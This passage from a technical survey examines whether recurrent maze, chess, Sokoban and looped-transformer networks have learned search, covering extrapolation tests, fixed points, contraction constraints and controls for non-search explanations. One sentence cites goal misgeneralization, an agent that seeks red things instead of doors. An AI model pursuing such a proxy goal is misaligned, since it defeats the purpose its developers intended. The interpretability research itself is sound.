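These results are very strong evidence against lookup. Training on 9×9 mazes could teach the network many local patterns, but a local pattern doesn't show which of two corridors eventually leads to a goal hundreds of squares away. The network has to pass information along the corridors, and it did so accurately over far more iterations than it ran in training. But solving a maze without loops doesn't require comparing routes, so these results provide little evidence about search.

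Chess should be a better domain for detecting learned search, but the gains were much smaller. Recall and progressive loss together added about four percentage points, and either one alone gave most of that. Both also helped on harder puzzles, but Bansal and colleagues found an apparent ceiling that neither removed. A network that had learned to examine moves and replies might have gained more from extra iterations. However, a puzzle may also have a high rating because it contains an unusual pattern, and extra iterations would not help a network recognize a pattern it had never learned.

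### Damaging the features midway

Because recall supplies the puzzle at every iteration, a network might recover from damage to its features. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 13×13 mazes, which the network with both changes normally solved in about 22 iterations.

At iteration 50, after the network had solved the maze, they replaced all its features with zeros, and it solved the maze again. Replacing the features with zeros after the first iteration hardly slowed it down, and adding random noise at that point raised the average solving time from 22.1 to 25.1 iterations. Networks without recall solved no mazes after either change. Networks with recall therefore didn't need the features from p and could build a solution from the repeated puzzle alone.

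The researchers also changed the puzzle itself after 50 iterations. When they moved the end of a maze two steps closer to the start, the network corrected its path within a few iterations. In prefix sums, they flipped one input bit, which reverses every output bit from that position onward. Recovery time fell linearly as the flipped bit moved toward the end of the string, as we would expect if the correction travels along the string at a steady speed.

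In another experiment, the network ran on maze B for 50 iterations and was then given maze A, with the features from maze B still in place. In every test it replaced the solution to B with the solution to A, after 28.8 iterations on average. Starting from a wrong solution was only slightly slower than starting afresh.

Bansal and colleagues hypothesized that these networks continually compare their solution with the puzzle. The results fit that hypothesis, but they would also fit any process whose final state depends only on the puzzle it keeps receiving. In much the same way, a thermostat, one of Demski's examples of control, brings a room back to its set temperature after someone opens a window.

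The maze swap excludes some simpler procedures. The features from maze B would already have ruled out many squares on the correct path through maze A, so the network must be able to restore squares as well as remove them. Plain dead-end filling could not recover from the swap because it never reopens a blocked square.

### Whether the network has to settle

A natural explanation for this recovery is that each puzzle has a fixed point, a set of features φ* that the recurrent block leaves unchanged:

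φ* = r([φ*, x]).

Bansal and colleagues measured the size of the change at each iteration, ‖φₖ − φₖ₋₁‖. The change shrank in networks with recall and exploded in those without. They concluded that the networks with recall seemed to converge to fixed points, which would also explain why those networks could run for thousands of iterations without losing the answer.

In 2022, Cem Anil and colleagues proposed a weaker condition called path independence. A path-independent network shows the same long-run behavior whatever features it starts from, but that behavior may be a repeating cycle, according to *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024). Anil's group had seen signs of such cycles in networks that answered correctly.

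Knutson and colleagues ran the best maze network from Bansal's group for 3,000 iterations on 100 mazes of each size, then recorded its features for about 400 more iterations. On 59×59 mazes, the features never settled at a fixed point. They alternated between two points in 98 mazes and between two loops in the other two. Even on 9×9 mazes, the size used in training, they reached a fixed point in only 15 of the 100. Yet with 3,000 iterations the network solved every test maze up to 99×99, as long as the mazes differed from the training set only in size.

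The comparison network, from Anil's group, defines its answer as a fixed point of its repeated step. Its features reached a fixed point in every maze, but it made more mistakes on mazes larger than 59×59. Reaching a fixed point was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

The output head ignores much of what the features contain, so a network can alternate between two states and still give the same answer. One feature might switch between +1 and −1 forever while the features that mark the path stay the same. The change per iteration would then level off above zero, and a rule that halts the network when its features stop changing would never take effect. On a plot scaled to fit large early changes, the curve could easily look like convergence to a fixed point.

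The answer stays correct as the network alternates between the two states, so they are not two candidate routes. Convergence, like the leveling-off in Sokoban, is equally consistent with search and with other kinds of iteration.

### Making success repeatable

The best results from 2022 were hard to reproduce reliably. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) trained 30 prefix-sum networks with recall and progressive loss, but with 32 features per position instead of the 400 that Bansal and colleagues used. Only two of the 30 exceeded 90% accuracy on 512-bit strings.

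Bear and colleagues traced the problem to layers that can enlarge the features. If each iteration makes them 5% larger, they grow about fourfold over 30 iterations but almost 40-billionfold over 500. A network can therefore seem stable in training and fail only when run for longer.

Their remedy was to make the recurrent block a contraction. For any two sets of features φ and φ′, the block must bring them closer together:

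‖r(φ, x) − r(φ′, x)‖ ≤ K‖φ − φ′‖, with K < 1.

After t iterations, the gap between two states is at most Kᵗ times its original size. Because K is below 1, every starting point leads to the same fixed point. To enforce this, the researchers divided each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer could stretch its input. They also replaced the block's shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output, with weighted averages. K has to stay close to 1 because information needs time to cross a large puzzle. After 100 iterations, up to 37% of a difference can remain with K = 0.99, compared with less than 0.003% with K = 0.9.

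Of 30 networks with these constraints, 28 exceeded 90% on 512-bit strings. On chess, the constrained networks peaked at about the same performance as before, so instability was probably not the main obstacle there.

Bear and colleagues also tried the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. The best tour is generally very hard to find, and comparing possible tours is a natural approach. After training on 15 cities with 45 iterations, their network produced tours about 40% longer than those found by always going to the nearest unvisited city. On 30 cities with 120 iterations, its tours were 72% longer than those from the same rule, though still less than half the length of random ones. The network had learned something that carried over to larger problems, but it showed no sign of an effective search.

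In *NeuralSolver*, Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024) trained ten copies of the Bansal maze network with progressive loss and tested them on images about five times as wide as the training images. Accuracy averaged 91.1%, with a standard deviation of 27.4 points, about what you would expect if nine networks were almost perfect and one solved few mazes. Their own design used a ConvLSTM, the kind of layer found in the DRC, and received the puzzle at every iteration. It was trained without progressive loss and solved all the mazes in all ten runs, so progressive loss is only one way to get stable behavior.

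*DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation when it trained networks with recall on 9×9 mazes and tested them on 31×31 mazes. With ordinary training, the networks solved an average of 73.9% of the larger mazes, but one run solved nearly all of them and another only about 48%. Progressive loss hardly changed the average, at 75.0%. A successful network therefore shows what a design can learn, but another training run of the same design may do much worse.

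Tran and colleagues added a second network, a critic, to training. The critic learns to give slightly blurred versions of correct solutions higher scores than the recurrent network's answers. The recurrent network learns both to match the correct solutions and to raise the critic's scores for its answers. With this method, accuracy on 31×31 mazes reached 99.9%.

On chess, networks with ordinary training reached 80.8% accuracy after 30 iterations but fell to 0.9% after 50, so recall alone did not prevent overthinking. The critic raised the peak to 84.8%, but accuracy still dropped to 11.1%. Progressive loss kept accuracy at 83.5%. It seems to help a network keep the answer once found, while the critic helps with finding it.

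They also tested another recurrent design, the Tiny Recursive Model, on Sudoku. It was trained on puzzles with 20% of the cells hidden. On puzzles with 50% hidden, it solved 32.3% at a depth of 42 layers and 32.6% at 84. With the critic, the same increase in depth raised accuracy from 37.5% to 38.5%. Harder Sudokus leave more possible ways to fill the grid, so a network that could use the extra depth to explore them should have gained more.

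Tran and colleagues conclude that current recurrent models lack explicit mechanisms for verification, structured exploration and backtracking. None of the designs does have a component for these, but a network might still learn something similar within its features, and their experiments did not look for it there. However, the small gains on Sudoku give little reason to suspect that the Tiny Recursive Model learned to do so.

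### Looped transformers and the useful window

Looped transformers apply the same layers repeatedly, so an experimenter can change their depth after training. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed mathematically what happens when such a network runs for more loops than it did in training. They found that the extra loops help only within a limited range.

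The task is to decide which pairs of points in a graph, a network of linked points, have a path between them. The input is a matrix P in which each point has weight on itself and its direct neighbors. Repeatedly multiplying P by itself spreads each point's weight along the links until it covers every point that can be reached. The simplified transformer has a single attention block and no softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into proportions.

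Yang and colleagues showed that, from a symmetric starting point, training leads this block to a rule that raises its matrix to the third power at every loop. After t loops, the state is

Hₜ = E + gₜ(P^(3ᵗ) − E),

where E is a matrix that gives every pair of points the same weight. The term P^(3ᵗ) carries the information about links, and gₜ sets its strength. If gₜ stayed at 1, extra loops could only help.

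Training makes gₜ slightly smaller than 1. After K loops, the number used in training, the weight has not spread perfectly, so the matrix still contains some error. Shrinking the part that carries both the useful information and the error reduces the average error a little. For training with K loops the best value is

gₜ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−(3ᵗ − 1)/(3ᴷ − 1)),

where δ is the average squared error left after K loops and κ is the average number of separate groups of points beyond the first. The exponent roughly triples with each loop, so a bias that is negligible in training eventually overwhelms the information about links.

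In one example, the researchers trained the block with three loops on eight separate chains of four points, then tested it on two chains of 16, where six loops gave a perfect answer. Here δ/κ is about 0.00022, so gₜ is 0.9998 after three loops and 0.994 after six, then falls to 0.61 after ten and 0.22 after eleven. If the network reports a connection whenever its normalized score exceeds one half, the formulas guarantee correct answers from six loops to ten. At eleven, the network wrongly connects the two chains.

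In experiments on random graphs, accuracy also rose and then fell as the number of loops increased. Training with more loops widened the useful range of loop counts because it left less error to compensate for, but it could also make training much harder. From one starting point, networks with up to four loops learned the rule, while those with six or eight barely improved under the same computing budget.

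Within its window, this network passes both behavioral tests. But its rule is known exactly, and it spreads weight along every link at once without generating candidate paths to compare.

The window may not apply to every looped network. The block in this analysis receives the graph only at the start, like the 2021 networks whose answers got worse with more iterations, while the best maze networks receive the puzzle at every iteration and stayed accurate for thousands of iterations. The analysis also depends on its simplified attention and symmetric starting point. Still, it shows that a small bias in an otherwise sound rule can cause a decline after too many loops, so overthinking is not evidence that a network relied on lookup.

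## Choosing harder instances and interpreting a failure

The string and maze experiments made problems harder mainly by making them larger. But a larger problem may require only the same kinds of decisions as a small one, and even a small problem can be difficult in a way that no training example was. The same network can therefore pass or fail the extrapolation test depending on how the experimenter makes the instances harder. A network can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether it searches.

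### What makes an instance harder

| What increases | In a maze | In Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Input size | A wider grid | A wider board |
| Solution length | A long, winding corridor | Targets many pushes away |
| Number of objects | A second goal to visit | Seven boxes instead of four |
| Branching | More junctions and more routes | More pushes to choose from |
| New structure | Loops, after training without any | Two boxes that compete for one target |

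These properties usually change together, since a larger maze tends to have a longer solution and more junctions, but an experimenter can separate them. A single corridor that winds back and forth across a 59×59 grid has a very long solution and no junctions, so it tests whether a network can carry a computation a long way. A 9×9 maze with all its inner walls removed has only 25 cells, but 70 equally short routes connect its opposite corners, so it tests whether the network can settle on one route when several would do.

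Size alone is a weak test for a convolutional network, which can accept larger grids because each layer applies the same weights to every small window of the grid. A 59×59 maze has 43 times as many positions as a 9×9 maze, but if the same generator made both, almost every window contains a pattern that appeared in training. Shared weights also mean the network doesn't have to learn that a corridor in a far corner works like one near the middle. A larger maze still tests whether the repeated step stays accurate over longer distances and more iterations, but not how the network handles a choice that never appeared in small mazes.

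Different measures of difficulty can also rank the same instances differently. Taufeeque and colleagues solved their Sokoban levels with A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps many partial solutions and extends the most promising one first. Levels that needed more thinking steps had longer solutions, but the number of thinking steps was at best weakly related to the number of positions A* examined. The researchers took this as a sign that the DRC works differently from A*. It is weaker evidence against search in general, because the A* count depends on a rough estimate of the remaining work, calculated by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target. Different levels might be hard for a search with a better estimate.

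### More boxes on the same board

Guez and colleagues made Sokoban harder without changing the size of the board. They trained agents on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven. With seven boxes, the DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by 3.5%, and it still solved more than 90% of levels. The DRC(1,1)'s performance fell by 18.5%, to below 80% of levels.

On a board with 40 open squares, there are 91,390 ways to place four identical boxes and about 18.6 million ways to place seven. Such a small loss across a 200-fold increase is hard to explain if the agent was looking up whole positions. But the small loss doesn't show that the DRC(3,3) considered more alternatives. The convolutional layers apply the same weights around every box, so extra boxes may add little difficulty as long as the agent can deal with them one at a time. Testing seven-box levels where the order of delivery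 matters would be more informative, and a conventional solver could identify those levels.

The DRC(1,1) may have lost more simply because it learned a less reliable method. When Guez and colleagues trained both networks on only 10,000 levels, the DRC(1,1)'s solve rate was 33.5 percentage points lower on unseen levels than on training levels, while the DRC(3,3)'s was 6.5 points lower. The unseen levels were no harder than the training levels, so the smaller network generalized poorly even without added boxes.

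Poor extrapolation is weak evidence about whether an agent looks ahead. In 2017, Racanière and colleagues built an agent designed to look ahead by simulating possible futures with a learned model of the game. In the same seven-box setup, it lost 34%, extrapolating worse than either DRC.

### Boards that the output layer cannot accept

The convolutional part of the DRC can process a board of any size, but the complete agent can't, because its output layer flattens the final features into one list and has a separate set of weights for each item. If the layer is built for a 10×10 board with 32 features per square, it has weights for 3,200 items. A 16×16 board produces 8,192 items, and the layer has no weights for the additional 4,992.

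Taufeeque and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the output layer. They trained a probe to predict the agent's next move from the features at each square, then combined its outputs across all squares using their average, maximum and the proportion that were positive. They fitted this combination to the original layer's choices on 3,000 ordinary levels. The new output layer predicted moves with 77.9% accuracy on medium levels, so it was an imperfect substitute. They then tested the modified agent on a public collection of human-designed levels, with a limit of 1,000 steps.

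| Board size | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side longer than 10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest levels the agent solved, including one of 18×21 squares, had three to four times the area of a training level. This is good evidence that much of the agent's ability lies in the convolutional part rather than in the output layer used in training.

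The falling success rate is harder to interpret, because the larger levels were also more difficult in other ways. The agent solved 87% of a set made for children and none of the 50 levels in a set named "Sokoban". Comparing levels within one set reduces this problem. In "Sokoban Jr. 1", the agent solved 14 of the 19 levels with both sides longer than ten (74%) and 37 of the other 41 (90%). Size still seems to matter there, but much less than in the overall figures.

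Extra thinking steps helped on most of the sets, though two to four were usually enough. One large level needed 128 steps. If the experimenters had stopped at 16, as in many earlier tests, they would have counted that level as beyond the agent's ability.

Taufeeque and colleagues also built zig-zag levels, where the agent must push boxes from the left side of the board through vertical lanes to targets on the right. The levels are long but straightforward. The agent solved every size up to 15×15, which has five lanes, and failed at 16×16 and above no matter how many thinking steps it had. In the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the whole route.

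This failure shows a limit on how far the agent's computation extends, but it is weak evidence about whether the agent compares plans. The convolutional layers may lose information over long distances. The shortcut that spreads an average of the features may work differently on a larger board, or the replacement output may give wrong moves because the researchers fitted it only on small boards. Reading the planned box movements from the features would help distinguish these explanations. If the features contained a complete route through a 16×16 level, the replacement output would be at fault.

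The agent can also fail on a level that is not large. Taufeeque and colleagues describe one in which it tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. A search that evaluates complete plans should easily detect that two parts of a plan conflict, so this failure is more relevant to whether the agent searches than failing on a long zig-zag. But this is only one level, and a search over fragments of plans might never put the conflicting parts together.

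### A different starting point

Knutson and colleagues found that Bansal and colleagues' best maze network solved every test maze up to 99×99. In those mazes, as in the training mazes, the start was always a dead end, with only one open neighbor. When the researchers allowed the start to be almost any cell, that network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72, and the accuracy of the fixed-point network from Anil's group fell from 1.00 to 0.94.

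The new mazes were no larger than the training mazes and still had no loops, so they were not harder by any ordinary measure. Dead-end filling would solve them all, because it never blocks the start, however many neighbors the start has. The network had learned a procedure that works on mazes with more than a hundred times the area of the training mazes but depends on an incidental feature of the training data.

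A random start can still be a dead end, so the network's accuracy on starts with several neighbors was probably below 0.72. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of neighbors increased. The failure rate stayed fairly stable as the mazes got larger, and more iterations did not fix the failures. Some wrong answers were off by only one or two pixels, while others were missing large parts of the path.

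Knutson and colleagues would have had reason to conclude that the network had learned a general method for mazes without loops if they had tested only larger mazes, and might have concluded that it relied heavily on memorized patterns if they had changed only the start. Together, the two results suggest that the network learned a reusable step that goes wrong near the start. Extra iterations can apply a sound step across a larger maze, but they can't fix a step that handles one kind of cell wrongly.

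### Mazes with more than one route

Loops test search more directly, because two or more routes may reach the goal and the network has to choose the shortest.

Suppose a corridor splits around a block and rejoins before the goal, with three cells on one side and seven on the other. Blocking dead ends will never remove either side, because every cell in the loop has at least two open neighbors. A network that followed this rule would end with both sides still in its answer, and further iterations would not change that answer.

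Knutson and colleagues added loops to the mazes by opening each remaining wall with probability p, which they call the percolation constant. The maze network's accuracy fell rapidly as p rose above zero, and running it for more than 30 iterations did not help. The network often kept whole loops in its answer, as dead-end filling would. This is much better evidence against search than the zig-zag failure, because the task required choosing between routes and the network kept the alternatives.

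Failure on mazes with loops doesn't show that the network could not have learned to choose between routes. In a maze without loops, removing the dead ends and finding the shortest route always give the same answer, so training on such mazes never favored one over the other. Knutson and colleagues compare this with goal misgeneralization, as in Hubinger and colleagues' example of an agent that seeks red things instead of doors.

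The scoring rule accepted only valid paths of minimal length, so a network that marked both sides of a loop and a network that chose the longer side both failed, although the second had at least settled on one route. In one example maze, one of the networks that Knutson and colleagues trained themselves gave a valid but longer route. Counting such answers separately would show more about how a network handles alternatives than a single accuracy figure does.

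### Adding loops to the training data

An obvious remedy is to train on mazes with loops. Knutson and colleagues kept the training mazes at 9×9 and trained new networks with different values of p. They used the Bansal design and a simpler fixed-point design of their own, with a 30-layer feed-forward network for comparison.

Even p = 0.01 raised overall accuracy sharply, especially for the Bansal design, although it adds very few loops. A 9×9 maze without loops has 16 walls that could be opened between neighboring cells, so the chance that at least one opens is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The other 85% of training mazes were unchanged. The researchers suggest that the few mazes with loops may have pushed the network toward a different class of algorithm that can handle them.

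As p increased further, overall accuracy kept rising, but the networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes. The Bansal design no longer solved larger mazes perfectly, and its performance fell as the test mazes differed more from the training mazes. Knutson and colleagues could not match its answers to those of any known algorithm.

Part of the difficulty may come from how p interacts with size. At p = 0.01, a 9×9 maze gains 0.16 loops on average, while a 59×59 maze, with 841 walls that could open, gains about 8.4. So a larger maze with the same p has much more new structure as well as more cells. To test size alone, an experimenter would have to keep the number of loops constant, or at least report it.

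Another explanation for the trade-off is that filling dead ends is a simple local rule that works at every size, while choosing between routes requires comparing their lengths. That comparison is harder to learn in a form that works for lengths outside the training range. A network could learn to compare routes of up to 20 cells and fail with routes of 200. It would then fail the size test, but it might still be closer to search than a network that passed by filling dead ends.

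### Failures that more steps cannot fix

A network that searches might fail either test because its output layer doesn't accept a larger input, its features become unstable over many iterations, or it already solves nearly every test instance. An experimenter can check for the first two problems by reading the answer from earlier features and measuring whether the features keep growing, and can avoid the third by choosing instances that the network solves about half the time.

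A fixed number of layers is a more basic obstacle. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a feed-forward agent with nine blocks of layers on Sokoban. It had no memory, so extra thinking steps could not help it. Yet a probe predicted the directions of future box movements with an F1 score of 84.5%, and still had about 80% accuracy for moves 50 steps ahead. Probes on single layers showed the plan improving through the early and middle layers. The agent formed a long plan from scratch within one pass at every move. The extra-computation test would not detect this planning, although a plan alone is not evidence of search.

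The same problem arises in chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. The full engine also runs a tree search outside the network. The researchers removed that search, leaving a 15-layer transformer that takes a single position and outputs a probability for each legal move. The transformer represents each of the 64 squares separately, so researchers can look for information about a future move in the representation of the square where that move will end.

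"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version did not, which left 22,500 of an initial 900,000. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the later rook move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that altered the best move. They then copied Leela's activations for one square from the changed position into its computation for the original. At layer 10, copying the activations for the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the first move's target and the square they had changed,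 averaged only 0.55.

They also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carried information from the third move's target back to the first move's target. Removing this single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move's target with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights.

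This is strong evidence that Leela uses information about future moves in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, which they regard as the difference between look-ahead and search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several move sequences and can process information up to seven moves ahead, though both abilities vary greatly with the position. Considering several sequences is closer to search, but the network would also have to evaluate them and use those evaluations to choose a move.

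Leela could therefore look ahead and still fail a puzzle that depends on a move beyond its range. It might also fail one within its range. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' experiments using puzzles that the network gets wrong, to test whether look-ahead fails or works normally but is overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. A wrong move is then poor evidence that the network lacks the mechanism for finding the right one.

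### Algorithms limited by the number of layers

The limit is easier to see in smaller transformers. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a chosen leaf. The model received each tree as a shuffled list of links and solved 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

The first layer joins the two ends of each link. Starting from the goal, each later layer can find the parent of the current node. If the links are 3→7, 7→12 and 12→5 and the goal is 5, the second layer finds 12, the third finds 7 and the fourth finds 3. The researchers call this backward chaining. With L layers, the network can climb at most L − 1 links, which is five here. When they replaced each layer's contribution with one from another tree that had the same node at that step, the network performed almost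 as well on paths of up to five links.

For longer paths, the network runs the same procedure from several other nodes in parallel and joins the pieces that overlap. If that isn't enough, it falls back on a heuristic that favors child nodes with children of their own, since a leaf that isn't the goal can't lead to it. An experimenter who tested only long paths might see only this informed guessing and miss the step-by-step procedure the network uses on shorter ones.

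Backward chaining is iterative but doesn't involve search. Each node has only one parent, so climbing from the goal involves no choices, whereas descending from the root would require a choice at every fork. Joining parallel pieces is closer to search, because the network builds several partial paths and uses only some of them.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) reports that transformers use a more parallel method on general graphs. For every point in the graph, the transformer keeps a set of points reachable from that point, and each layer expands all of these sets. The number of points a set can cover grows exponentially with the number of layers. Saparov and colleagues call this search, but expanding a set of reachable points does not require comparing one route with another. The transformers learned the method only with a suitable training distribution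 and had more trouble as the graphs grew. Neither making the networks larger nor letting them write out intermediate steps solved the problem.

The training data may be part of the reason. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ, where the diameter is the greatest distance between two connected points. Three layers, for example, can handle a diameter of 27. Training graphs within this limit push the network toward the correct algorithm. Graphs beyond it push the network toward a heuristic based on how many links each point has, because the algorithm can't solve them. When the researchers removed the graphs beyond the limit from the training data, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm.

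Harder training examples can therefore make a network less likely to learn a general method. This might explain some of what happened when Knutson and colleagues added loops to their mazes. However, their recurrent networks could run for more steps, so depth was a less obvious limit.

The kind of graph matters as well as its size. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers reached nearly perfect accuracy on grid-shaped graphs but failed to generalize on graphs made of separate chains. According to the paper, a network can give each point in a grid a position in a low-dimensional space and judge from two positions whether a path connects them. Separate chains have no such simple layout. If this is right, the transformers succeeded on grids without following any path and failed on chains, where they would have had to follow one.

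## How a network can gain from computation without searching

A network can do better with more steps without using them to compare alternatives. It might use them to carry information across the input, complete a calculation that has no branches, fill an empty memory, average out noise or make more attempts. The improvement can also come from how an experimenter chooses among the network's answers. Each explanation predicts how performance should change with computation and suggests a control that could rule it out.

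### Signals that have to travel

A signal moves at most one pixel per 3×3 convolutional layer, and the maze networks with recall that Bansal and colleagues built apply five such layers per iteration. Four more layers lie outside the recurrent block. If a signal has to make 600 one-pixel moves along a corridor, those four layers can cover four of them, and the other 596 take at least 120 iterations, however good the network's method is.

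The length of the corridor matters more than the size of the image. A 600-pixel corridor can wind back and forth inside a square 60 pixels wide. Convolutional filters also pass information through walls, so after about 12 iterations every output in that square can depend on every input pixel in it. The network could in principle solve the maze by then, but a method that follows corridors would have covered only a tenth of the route. In the same experiments, the 201×201 mazes filled images 408 pixels wide, and a signal could travel about 10,000 pixels in 2,000 iterations.

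If travel time is the only limit, each maze has a threshold number of iterations at which the signal arrives and the answer becomes correct. Averaged over mazes with many path lengths, accuracy rises smoothly with iterations and then plateaus. Doubling every path length should roughly double the number of iterations needed to reach any given accuracy. A search that extends its candidates one pixel at a time would have the same thresholds, so this curve is compatible with search but isn't evidence for it.

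The natural control is to let signals travel faster without adding steps. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with dilated filters, which skip over pixels and so reach farther with the same number of weights. In recurrent networks, dilation raised accuracy on 13×13 mazes from 12.7% to 33.6% at an effective depth of 20 layers, and from 23.0% to 50.5% at 36. The researchers call the improvements slight, but accuracy more than doubled at both depths, which suggests that short reach was a large part of what held these networks back. Other factors also limited accuracy, because feed-forward networks with dilated filters and 36 layers reached only 26.5%. The dilated networks had the wider filters during training, so they may have learned a different method.

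Transformers avoid most of the travel time because attention lets any position read from any other within one layer. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small recurrent transformer that updates an internal state over as many as 16 steps. On 30×30 mazes, its solutions largely stabilized after the first step. We would expect this if convolutional maze networks spend most of their iterations moving information. However, each HRM step applies the model's layers several times, so the first step could also include a good deal of serial calculation.

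### Calculations with no alternatives

Prefix sums are the clearest case of a serial calculation without search. A network that settles b bits per iteration needs n/b iterations for a string of n bits. Bansal and colleagues' best networks needed 237 iterations for 512-bit strings, or about 2.2 bits per iteration, although information could have crossed the string in 102. The difference suggests that the networks use some of their layers to compute each bit as well as pass it along.

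In such a calculation, the number of correct bits rises steadily, but the share of completely correct strings stays near zero and then jumps as the last bits settle. The delay before the jump grows in proportion to the length of the string. An experimenter who recorded only completely correct answers would see a long wait followed by sudden success, and could easily mistake this for a search finding its solution.

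The number of iterations grows linearly with length partly because of the network's design. Prefix sums can also be computed in parallel, with every position adding the value one place back, then the value two places back, then four, and so on. Nine rounds are enough for 512 bits. A convolutional network can't read a value 256 places away in one iteration, so it would gain little from this method. Schwarzschild and colleagues asked whether other designs could learn procedures that take only logarithmic time. Iterations can therefore grow either linearly or logarithmically with length on the same task, even though it involves no search.

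Harder instances may benefit more from extra steps even when there is nothing to search for. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained looped transformers on arithmetic modulo 23, with the operators written first. For "× + 3 4 5", the network has to add 3 and 4, multiply by 5 to get 35, and give the remainder, 12. The expressions had up to ten operations, and the networks ran for up to six loops. Later loops still mattered for expressions with more operations. Sokoban levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer solutions, but the arithmetic task shows that this kind of pattern can occur without a choice between plans.

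To test for serial calculation, an experimenter can keep the calculation's length constant and change the number of alternatives. For example, two sets of mazes might both have 40-cell paths, but one set has two side corridors per maze and the other has 20. If all the side corridors are three cells long, filling dead ends takes the same number of rounds in both sets, and so does carrying a signal along the path. A network that explores side corridors one after another should need more iterations in the second set. A network that needs no more iterations might still be exploring all the corridors at once.

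### Memory that needs time to settle

A recurrent agent usually starts a level with an empty memory. Suppose that at each step it keeps half of its old memory and takes the other half from the current board. Its memory of the board then reaches 50% of its final strength after one step, 88% after three and 98% after six. During training, the agent mostly chose moves with a full memory, so it might choose badly with a weak one. A few idle steps before its first move would then help even if it never planned.

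This explanation predicts that performance will improve quickly and then level off after the same few steps on every level, because the settling time depends on the network and not the puzzle. The DRC's improvement fits this fairly well, because it had leveled off by 16 thinking steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues collected data to train their probes, they left out the first five steps of each level because the plan was still forming. In their feed-forward agent, which has no memory, the plan was no better later in the level. So the DRC's early improvement depends on its memory, but this would be true whether the memory was filling up with the board or with a developing plan. Levels that need more thinking steps also have longer solutions, which is evidence against settling as the whole explanation.

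A better control would fill the agent's memory with information about the wrong level. The agent could watch one board for six steps and keep its memory when the experimenter switches to the test level. If it then plays as well as it does after six steps on the test level itself, it needed only a full memory. If the gain disappears, the improvement came from information about the test level, unless the old memory was misleading the agent. A run that starts with an empty board would help check for that.

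Bansal and colleagues' experiment with swapped mazes is a similar control. Starting with a full set of features from another maze gave the network no advantage over an ordinary start, so it must have used most of its iterations to process the current maze.

Rodrigues and Kang tried other controls on the HRM while it solved very hard Sudokus. The model has two internal states, and it produces its answer from the one it updates less often. Freezing this slower state near the start reduced accuracy by 9.1%, while freezing it at step 8 barely reduced it. They also replaced the slower state with one from a different step of the same puzzle. A later state slightly improved accuracy, and an earlier one reduced it. When the state came from a different puzzle, the answer shifted toward that puzzle's digits. The state therefore holds puzzle-specific progress that builds up over about eight steps, which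 a generic warm-up would not explain.

Starting the network from several random states is also useful because it tests for path independence, which *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) studied. The starting state of a path-independent network can affect how long it takes to reach an answer, but not its final answer. If the answers from different starting states still differ after many iterations, some of the early gain may come from escaping a poor starting state.

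### Averaging out noise

Suppose a network receives a noisy signal about which of two answers is right, and the signal favors the right answer by half a standard deviation on average. A single reading picks the right answer 69% of the time, the average of four readings 84%, and the average of 16 readings 98%. More steps help because random errors cancel out, even though the network never works out anything new.

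The probability of choosing the right answer after t steps, with one reading per step, is Φ(m√t), where m is the right answer's average advantage in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The curve has no threshold, and each step adds less than the one before. Halving the noise takes four times as many steps. A larger puzzle needs more steps only if it is also noisier.

Averaging can explain a gain only if the network has a source of fresh noise, and many of these networks don't. If a deterministic network receives the same image at every step, the errors in the image are the same each time, so averaging can't remove them. Noise might come from sampling an agent's moves at random, or from drawing a network's layers at random, as in the random recursive models of Mohamud and Ravanelli. The Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues always takes its most probable move, so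 averaging probably doesn't explain its gain.

If the computation involves randomness, the experimenter can reuse the same random draws at every step. Averaging then has no noise to cancel, so its benefit should disappear. The experimenter can also compare one run of 20 steps with the average of four separate runs of five steps. If averaging explains the gain, the two should do about equally well. If the network builds on its earlier work, the 20-step run should do better.

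### Repeated attempts

A network can also improve by trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

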